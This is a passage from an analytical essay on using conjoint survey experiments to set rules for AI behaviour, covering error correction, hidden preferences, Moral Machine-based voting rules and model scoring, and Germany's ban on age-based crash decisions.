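$$\text{corrected AMCE} = \frac{\text{estimated AMCE}}{1-2\tau} = \frac{\text{estimated AMCE}}{\sqrt{2r-1}}.$$

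In the first section's example, refusing questions about medicines had an AMCE of 8 points. If 77% of repeated answers agree, $\tau$ is about 0.13 and the divisor is 0.735, so the corrected effect is 10.9 points. The refusing assistant's share of direct contests rises from 58% to 61%. Across the range of reliability in the eight experiments, the corrected effect would be between 10.2 and 11.8 points. The margin of error grows by a slightly larger proportion than the estimate because researchers also have to estimate the reliability.

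The correction divides every effect in a study by the same number, so the effects get larger but their order stays the same. Using one number is reasonable because Clayton and colleagues found no sign that reliability depended on which features a pair of profiles had. Correcting groups of people separately can still change the differences between them. About 82% of these differences grew after correction, and most of the rest shrank. In one published experiment, men and women differed by 4 points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorization, but by half a point after correction.

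Older studies seldom repeated a task, but researchers can still estimate their reliability. They measure how often people made the same choice in two tasks that differed in seven features, then six, then five, and extend the trend to zero differences. In all eight experiments, this estimate was close to the figure from the repeated task.

Correcting an estimate can make it a worse predictor of behavior. In the Swiss survey, the forced choice greatly exaggerated the advantage of being born in the country, and dividing by 0.735 would have moved that estimate even further from the votes. Real voters also make mistakes, so their votes reflect both their preferences and their mistakes.

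### Opinions that people hide

Repeating a question cannot detect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Someone who hides her dislike of Turkish applicants will probably hide it both times, so her answers will look reliable. Clayton and colleagues assume in their correction that errors are unrelated to what people prefer, and they note that social desirability bias might need a different correction.

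They also cite research that found little social desirability bias in conjoint experiments, and the Swiss test partly supports that finding. Although the country's constitution forbids discrimination by origin, respondents in the best format penalized Turkish and Yugoslav applicants about as much as voters had in secret. But they rejected far fewer applicants overall, which would make sense if some did not want to seem hostile to immigrants. People may reveal which applicants they like least while hiding how many they would reject. Careless respondents who accepted everyone would also have lowered the rejection rate, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

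Hidden preferences could matter a lot for AI companions. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) used a conjoint experiment to ask 1,989 Americans how interested they were in AI for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Interest was highest for practical uses and lowest for romance. Making the AI free raised interest sharply, but less for friendship and romance.

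Respondents also estimated how interested other people would be. These estimates exceeded their own stated interest, and the gap was larger for the uses that people said they wanted less. Ash and colleagues attribute the gap to stigma. They think people want AI companions more than they admit and reveal this when guessing about others. After adjusting for stigma, they estimate that a free romantic companion would benefit consumers overall.

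The same pattern could appear if everyone were honest. Suppose 60% of people want help with administration and 10% want an AI partner, and all of them say so. If people's guesses about others lean toward 50%, they might guess 58% for administration and 20% for an AI partner. The gap would then be largest for the least popular use. News stories about people in love with chatbots could have a similar effect.

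Some evidence suggests that people conceal romantic use. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, most young adults who have a partner and regularly interact romantically with chatbots had not fully told their partner about it. But they did report it in the survey, so people who hide this use from a partner may still disclose it to researchers. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots, but that figure also depends on what people are willing to report. Records of actual use, collected with users' consent, would be a better check on Ash and colleagues' estimate.

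### Judging a chatbot's replies

Respondents can also judge an AI's replies instead of descriptions of its behavior. In Zheng, Hu and colleagues' *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 Americans each made eight requests to chatbots and rated the replies. The researchers gave every request a purpose. For example, a participant asking how vaccines work might be asked to imagine being a medical student, or someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. The replies, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in advance, ranged from a full answer to a refusal with no explanation.

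The type of reply explained 21.9% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's purpose explained 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on refusing well instead of detecting harmful intent. However, the figure for purpose is an average over replies, and their most detailed model implies that a harmful purpose raised ratings for some replies and lowered them for others. The table shows the model's predictions in points on a seven-point scale, relative to a full answer to a harmless request.

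| Reply | Harmless purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.3 |
| Vague answer | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Refusal alone | −3.1 | −2.0 |

When the user's purpose was harmful, participants rated a refusal alone about 1.1 points more appropriate and a full answer 0.3 points less appropriate. These changes nearly cancel out across all the replies, so the average effect of a harmful purpose was only 0.07 points. Participants did take the purpose into account, but the type of reply affected their ratings much more. Even when the purpose was harmful, they rated a full answer 1.7 points above a refusal alone.

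The requests probably contributed to this. They seemed innocent, such as asking about the benefits of a balanced diet, and the researchers made sure no reply contained harmful content, so a full answer gave a would-be wrongdoer little help. Participants were also playing the wrongdoer themselves, and some may not have stayed in the role. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike blunt refusals of such requests, but it provides little evidence about requests where a full answer would be dangerous.

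Judging a reply differs from judging a description, as the vague answer shows. The researchers designed it to leave out specifics without saying so. Participants rated it higher than any refusal, and slightly more transparent than a refusal with an explanation, presumably because they did not notice what was missing. In a conjoint experiment, an assistant described as one that "withholds information without telling you" would probably do badly.

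People can't tell from a row in a table how irritating a refusal is, and they can't tell from a single reply what the assistant held back or how it treats other users. For questions about medicines, a researcher could show one group a description of each assistant's policy, another group its replies and a third group both. If the third group's ratings were close to the second's, knowing the policy would matter little to people once they had seen the replies.

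### Does answering change the answer?

A conjoint experiment may also change the values it is meant to measure. Respondents who have never thought about privacy in traffic systems have to decide within seconds how much of it they would give up for safety. In the seven-country experiment, respondents' preference for government authority grew stronger as they completed more tasks.

*Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (An and Zhu, 2026) is a registered experiment designed to test this directly. The researchers plan to have 2,000 people rate the importance of traffic efficiency, safety and privacy from 1 to 9. About 1,800 will then make two forced choices between AI traffic systems, while the other 200 read a neutral description. Everyone will then rate the three values again. The registry lists the study as in development, with an end date of December 31, 2026, and has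 no results.

Comparing the two groups will show whether making the choices changes people's ratings more than reading about the subject does. If individual ratings typically move by about two points between the two surveys, the comparison's margin of error will be about 0.3 points. But most conjoint experiments have more than two tasks, so a small change here would not rule out a larger one in those experiments. A change also would not show which answer to use. People might care less about privacy afterwards because they had thought it through, or because the survey never offered them privacy and safety together.

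Using an AI can change preferences too. In Shi, Fang and colleagues' *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they would rather tell a human or an AI about an emotional experience. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whatever their initial preference. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. A survey of people who have never confided in an AI may therefore predict poorly what they will want after trying it.

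### Real choices about AI

No experiment on AI has had a test as good as the Swiss one, although researchers have started to measure choices closer to real ones. Shi and colleagues can compare what people wanted with how they rated an actual conversation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures demand by whether participants want the same language model for a later task. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), participants could give points they had earned, and believed were worth money, to an AI representative, so their answer came at a cost. None of these studies checks the effects of several features at once.

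Market data could help test whether people's stated choices of AI assistants match their real ones. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2026) is a registered experiment in which about 5,000 Americans choose ten times between assistants that differ in provider, performance and price. They can also answer "None", so the results will give a predicted adoption rate to compare with the real one. The registry has no results for this study either. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users about the platforms they choose and how they value data-handling features. Companies' records could show whether users pay for the features they say they value. But market shares alone would not show which feature attracted users, because real assistants differ in many ways.

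A closer equivalent of the Swiss test would make some survey choices real. A company could show 2,000 users pairs of assistants that differ in whether they delete conversations and whether they say how sure they are. Half the users would choose hypothetically, and the other half would know the company would pick one of their ten choices at random and give them the assistant they chose for the next month. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference between the two AMCEs for a feature would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The company could ask again after the month to see whether using the assistant had changed anyone's preferences.

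An employer could do the same by letting applicants choose between an AI's decision tomorrow and a human's in three weeks. That would show whether they would wait that long for a human, although someone who needs a job quickly might choose the AI and still think the employer should not use it. For self-driving cars, researchers could let passengers choose how much room their car leaves for cyclists. They cannot test the Moral Machine's dilemmas this way, because nobody can ethically stage the crashes and real ones are too rare and too varied.

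## From survey estimates to rules for AI behavior

A developer who trusts a survey's estimates still has to decide what an AI system should do. Some researchers have used conjoint results as behavior targets, which are statements of what a system should do that developers can use to write its rules, train it or score it. One team turned data from the Moral Machine website into a program that decides whom a car should save. Others score language models by how closely their choices match those of the site's visitors. Both approaches use people's choices as the standard for a machine's choices, and survey data alone cannot justify doing so.

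### A voting rule learned from the Moral Machine

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed that a car facing an unavoidable crash should choose what to do by a kind of instant vote. The team included several of the Moral Machine's creators and used 18.3 million choices made by 1.3 million visitors to the site.

For each visitor, they estimated how much weight she gave to 23 features of a group, such as the number of girls in it or whether it was crossing illegally. If $\beta$ is her list of weights and $x$ and $z$ describe the two groups, the model predicts that she will spare $x$ with probability

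$$\Phi\left(\beta \cdot (x - z)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. They then averaged the weights of all 1.3 million people. In a crash, the car would add up the average weights for each group and spare the group with the higher total. The averaging has to happen in advance because a car has only a split second to decide. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the system only for cases in which the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

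"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" proves that once people's weights have been averaged, nearly every common voting rule, including the Borda count, picks the same group to save. This agreement doesn't settle whether a majority should prevail over a minority with stronger preferences, because averaging already lets strong preferences outweigh a majority. Suppose one person strongly favors passengers, with a weight of +3, and four people slightly favor pedestrians, with weights of −0.5 each. The average is +0.2, so the car saves the passengers, although a simple vote would go four to one for the pedestrians.

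Noothigattu and colleagues report that their system is 98.2% accurate when a car chooses between two groups. That figure is how often the average model's choice matches the winner of a Borda count among the individual models, so it shows that averaging loses little in practice, not that the individual models represent people accurately. Visitors made about 14 choices each and each model has 23 weights, so many different sets of weights will usually fit one person's choices perfectly. In a simulation with only ten features, models learned from 30 choices per person picked the correct winner 84% of the time.

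*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticizes averaging people's weights for giving minorities too little influence. Suppose 30% of people share one set of weights and 70% share another, both groups feel equally strongly, and all kinds of crashes are equally common. If the two sets of weights are unrelated (at right angles), the car sides with the minority in about 26% of the crashes on which the groups disagree. The minority loses influence as the disagreement deepens. If the weights are nearly opposite, at an angle of 150 degrees, the car sides with the minority in only about 13% of those crashes.

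*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules meant to give each group its fair share of wins over a long series of decisions. The researchers tried these rules on Moral Machine data, with models of whole countries as the voters, but warned that the results do not show such models are fit for real use. Sharing wins over time could work for a committee that funds projects every year, but a pedestrian gains nothing if the car favored people like her in an earlier crash.

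### Scoring language models against the human average

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from psychology experiments, 62 of them moral dilemmas, and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. They used AMCEs to compare how much a factor, such as whether a death was avoidable, changed the answers of people and of language models. They called a match "agreement" instead of "accuracy" to avoid implying that more agreement is always better.

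Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave written versions of the crashes to four models, including GPT-4, and estimated the same nine AMCEs that Awad and colleagues had estimated for visitors. If $m_j$ is a model's AMCE for factor $j$ and $h_j$ is the human one, the model's distance from people is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{9}(m_j-h_j)^2}.$$

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) later applied this score to 75 model configurations. The distance from the human average fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size, and models that reason at length before answering came closer to that average than other models of the same size.

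We can see what raises the score by calculating it for some imaginary models. Each model in the table matches the human averages except where stated.

| Imaginary model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Matches all nine human averages | 0 |
| Gives no weight to social status | 0.35 |
| Gives status twice the human weight | 0.35 |
| Gives no weight to whether pedestrians cross legally | 0.35 |
| Always spares humans over pets | 0.42 |
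| Gives no weight to age, gender, fitness or status | 0.63 |
| Also always spares humans over pets and more people over fewer | 0.91 |
| Tosses a coin in every crash | 1.07 |

A model that treats executives and homeless people alike scores exactly as badly as one that favors executives twice as much as visitors did. The second-to-last model ignores everyone's personal characteristics and always saves as many people as it can. It scores only slightly better than a coin toss, though many people would consider its policy decent.

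The score also penalizes consistency. Visitors spared humans over pets in about 79% of choices, so a model that matches them has to kill a human to save a pet in about one such crash in five. Perhaps no visitor chose this way, because the average would be the same if 79% of people always spared humans and the rest always spared pets. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) used a similar score to test 19 models in more than 100 languages. GPT-4o Mini did worst, largely because it tended to make the same choice every time. For example, it always spared humans over pets. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) found that making models less certain brought their choices closer to people's. Varied answers may be useful in a model meant to represent the range of public opinion, but they would make a car behave erratically.

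Any bias in the human average also biases the target that models are scored against. If self-selection raised the visitors' AMCE for age by 10 points, a model that matched the public exactly on age would be 0.10 away from a perfect score. Visitors also favored high-status people in the crashes but mostly chose equal treatment on the sliders, so a model scores better by copying a preference that many visitors rejected.

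The 2026 result is therefore good evidence that larger models make choices more like those of the Moral Machine's visitors. Takemoto acknowledges that the score measures closeness to the visitors' average, not to a universal moral standard, but still recommends larger models for safety-critical uses partly on this basis. This reasoning holds only if the average is a good guide to what a car should do. Jin and colleagues are more careful and state that the human data describe how people responded, not how systems should act.

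Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, apply the Moral Machine's results to robots that must decide whom to help first. In one scenario, a robot can give a rehabilitation session to either a CEO or a homeless patient. They tested four language models in the languages of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, and checked whether the models' choices ranked the countries in the same order as the AMCEs of Moral Machine visitors. The models mostly did poorly, especially in Chinese and Japanese.

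This test assumes that a country's preferences about whom to kill also apply to whom to help. Ng and Kasneci say they are not prescribing what robots should do, and they recommend combining the audit with protections for people's rights. Without those protections, the test could mislead developers, because a robot that treated the CEO and the homeless patient equally in every country would count as failing to adapt to local culture.

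### From an estimate to a rule

A developer who turns the Moral Machine's result on age into a rule for cars has to accept a series of claims, each of which requires a further assumption.

| Claim | Further assumption |
|---|---|
| Being young made visitors more likely to spare a group | The software assigned ages at random, and visitors understood the pictures |
| It would have the same effect on the public's choices | Visitors resemble other people in how much age matters to them |
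| It would have the same effect in real conditions | People would choose the same way when ages and outcomes are uncertain |
| Most people want cars to save the young | The average does not come from an intense minority, and people would not rather have cars ignore age |
| People would endorse this rule on reflection | They would still want it after considering its consequences and the arguments against it |
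| Cars should follow the rule | What people want on reflection settles the matter, and nobody has a right that the rule would violate |

The fifth claim, like the four tested in earlier sections, is about people, so researchers can test it too. They could tell respondents that a rule favoring the young might also favor a 40-year-old over a 45-year-old, or ask them to imagine living under it at 80. They could also let respondents hear both sides and discuss the rule before answering again. If support fell sharply, the original answers would be a poor basis for a rule.

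One simple test is to remind people that every robot's behavior depends on decisions engineers made in advance, which survey questions about robots rarely mention. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 Americans about a runaway train carrying four miners. Diverting it would save all four but kill another miner on a side track. Each respondent read one of four versions, which differed in whom respondents had to judge.

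| Whom respondents judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, with a note that engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally. But just mentioning the engineers reduced the share who wanted the robot to divert the train by about 10 percentage points. When respondents judged the engineers, the share was 13 points lower than for the robot alone, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The difference between the engineers and the repairman was smaller and could be due to chance.

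Chen and Xie suggest that people apply stricter moral rules when they can see human decisions behind a machine's behavior. Respondents may also have inferred from "the company's engineers" that the business had planned for a miner's death, which would be a failure of information equivalence. Either way, the question about the engineers best matches a developer's decision, because she is in their position. The Moral Machine instead asked visitors what the car should do.

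In this experiment, most people favored diverting the train in every version of the question, so the choice of version would not change a rule based on majority opinion. If opinion were more evenly divided, a 13-point difference could reverse the majority.

### Germany's rule against distinctions by age

The sixth claim is about what cars should do, and more survey data cannot establish it. Germany's rules for self-driving cars show why. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. One forbids cars from distinguishing between people in unavoidable accidents based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition. In 2021, the German parliament included a similar ban in its law on driverless vehicles.

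Awad and colleagues compared the commission's rules with their own results. The rules put human life ahead of animal life, as visitors did. They also leave room for programming cars to reduce the number of people injured, which visitors strongly favored. But the ban on distinctions by age conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

This conflict does not show that the German rule is wrong. Support for ignoring age ranged from 41% to 77% in the studies that offered a third answer, so what the public wants is unclear. Even a clear majority for saving the young would not refute the main argument for the ban, which is that every person has an equal claim to protection, whatever other people think of her life. A right of this kind is meant to hold even when a majority would prefer to ignore it.

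A serious argument for letting cars favor the young is that an elderly person has already had the years that a child would lose. Age also differs from gender and race because everyone who lives long enough belongs to every age group, so a rule that favors the young could treat people equally over their whole lives. One reply is that people who are already old when the rule begins would face the added risk without ever having had the protection. Another is that a car allowed to weigh remaining years might also favor the healthy over the sick.

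Whether to accept the ban depends largely on which of these arguments is stronger. A conjoint experiment can show how strongly people favor saving the young, but not whether they had any of these arguments in mind. A government that adopts the ban can still use the results to prepare for the backlash Awad and colleagues predicted, for example by explaining its reasons before a car kills a child it could have saved.

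### Should public preferences set the standard?

One argument for following public preferences is that a few companies will otherwise decide how their systems treat everyone else. People who share the road with self-driving cars, for example, bear the risk but never agreed to the companies' rules. Noothigattu and colleagues add that philosophers have argued about ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, so developers cannot wait for the correct theory before deciding how a car should behave. They suggest that society's views can provide a reasonable approximation, and that many individual mistakes will cancel out when researchers combine people's answers.

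Public acceptance matters too. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, rules that frighten people away from them could lead to more deaths. A hospital or an employer also needs the people it serves to trust its systems.

These are good reasons to consult the public, but they do not justify treating an average of survey answers as the standard. Averaging cancels out mistakes only when people make different ones, so it does not remove a prejudice that most people share. A vote's legitimacy also depends partly on things such as public debate, courts that protect rights and the chance to vote again. The Moral Machine's visitors had none of these and did not know that anyone might use their answers to program a car.

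In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the broader objection that preferences are a poor summary of what people value. They argue that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles and agreed on by the people affected. We already expect this of many professionals. A pharmacist answering a question about medicines, for example, is supposed to follow her profession's standards even if the average customer would prefer a more relaxed answer. Public preferences could inform these standards, but so would evidence about harm and the interests of people who rarely answer surveys.

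Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Job seekers who have never received an explanation for a rejection may have stopped expecting one, and so may give explanations little weight in a conjoint experiment. An employer who followed their answers would be using the effects of past treatment to justify continuing it. Researchers would find it hard to tell from a survey whether people care little about a safeguard or have given up on getting it, but they could compare these people's answers with those of similar people who have had the safeguard.

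### Other ways to ask

Many developers already use people's choices to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies from a language model, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. This resembles a conjoint experiment with whole replies as profiles, except that the developer does not randomize the features of the replies. If people prefer a reply that is longer, friendlier and more accurate, the comparison does not show which of these features mattered.

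In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an AI. The participants chose the topics themselves. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of answers. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. Participants disagreed openly about safety restrictions and about how human an AI should seem.

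Many respondents also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. A conjoint experiment would miss this distinction unless the researcher had thought to include it. But free text is a poor way to count how many people support a value, because someone who does not mention truthfulness may take it for granted. Classifying the answers requires judgment, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately. Free text works best as preparation for a conjoint experiment, since it shows which attributes people care about and which words mean different things to different people.

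Direct ratings can show whether people find any of the options acceptable. If an AI moderator removes a post, for example, respondents can rate the decision without comparing it with another one. Ratings also depend on the exact question. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 13% of respondents gave answers that seem to conflict. Most of them said both that the train should be diverted and that diverting it was impermissible.

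Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study how to combine such judgments into a list of options that society accepts. Each person says how much she likes each option and which ones she finds acceptable. The simplest rule accepts every option that enough people approve of, such as 50% or 90%. This can still leave a minority with something it finds intolerable, so they also propose a rule that lets groups block options. A group that makes up a share $s$ of the population can block an option if its members all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than a share $1-s$ of the options to it. The smaller the group, the more options its members must prefer to the one they want to block.

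Suppose 100 people consider five policies on medicines, and 21 of them all reject the same policy and rank it last. They prefer the other four policies, which are 80% of the options. A group of 21 needs more than 79%, so they can block the policy even if the other 79 people approve of it. Twenty people could not block it, because they would need more than 80%. The rule allows a minority to exclude a policy it finds intolerable but not to impose the one it likes best. In the car example, by contrast, averaging weights let one person in five choose for everyone.

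However, the rule shares a weakness with the uniform AMCE: the result depends on how the researcher writes the list of policies. If the researcher splits the other four policies into nine slightly different versions, 11 people can block the policy they rank last. Dong and colleagues also develop a version of the rule that makes a policy harder for small groups to block as more people approve of it.

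Some developers also publish the principles they use to train their models. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on such principles, then trained a model on the result. Unlike respondents to a conjoint experiment, participants could add their own statements. But a principle such as "be honest" can win broad support because people interpret it differently, and voting on principles separately does not show which should take priority when two conflict. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also object that the only participatory effort of this kind they found was limited to US citizens.

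### Where the estimates are useful

A conjoint experiment is well suited to ranking options that are already acceptable on other grounds. For example, an employer that has decided to keep its AI hiring system might have money for only one new safeguard. In the hiring experiment, the option to appeal to a human increased support more than twice as much as a bias audit did. That is a good reason to offer appeals if the choice is about what applicants value, but it doesn't justify skipping an audit that the law requires or that would protect a small group of applicants from discrimination.

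Conjoint experiments can also help find features on which people disagree. Averages can hide this disagreement because opposing preferences can cancel out. Researchers can start with topics on which people disagree in their free-text answers, such as how human an AI should seem, and then have each respondent rate enough profiles to show what they prefer and how strongly.

When people disagree about something that mainly affects the user, a developer can make it adjustable. The estimates can then help choose the default, though relying on the AMCE may lead to the wrong choice. In the earlier group of five, two people insisted on an assistant that refuses questions about medicines and three mildly preferred one that answers. The AMCE favored refusing. But if the assistant answers by default, the two who feel strongly will probably change the setting, and everyone gets what they want. If it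 refuses by default, the other three may not bother to change it. The default should suit people who are unlikely to change it, as long as it is safe for those who never look at the settings. An adjustable setting does not work for a car's treatment of pedestrians, because the passenger would be choosing a risk for someone else.

AMCEs are useful for predicting backlash because they reflect how strongly people hold their preferences, and people with strong preferences are more likely to complain, switch products or protest. Before removing human reviewers from a hiring system, an employer could test how much the change would reduce support and whether allowing appeals would restore it. The prediction will be more reliable if respondents have used similar systems and can reject both options.
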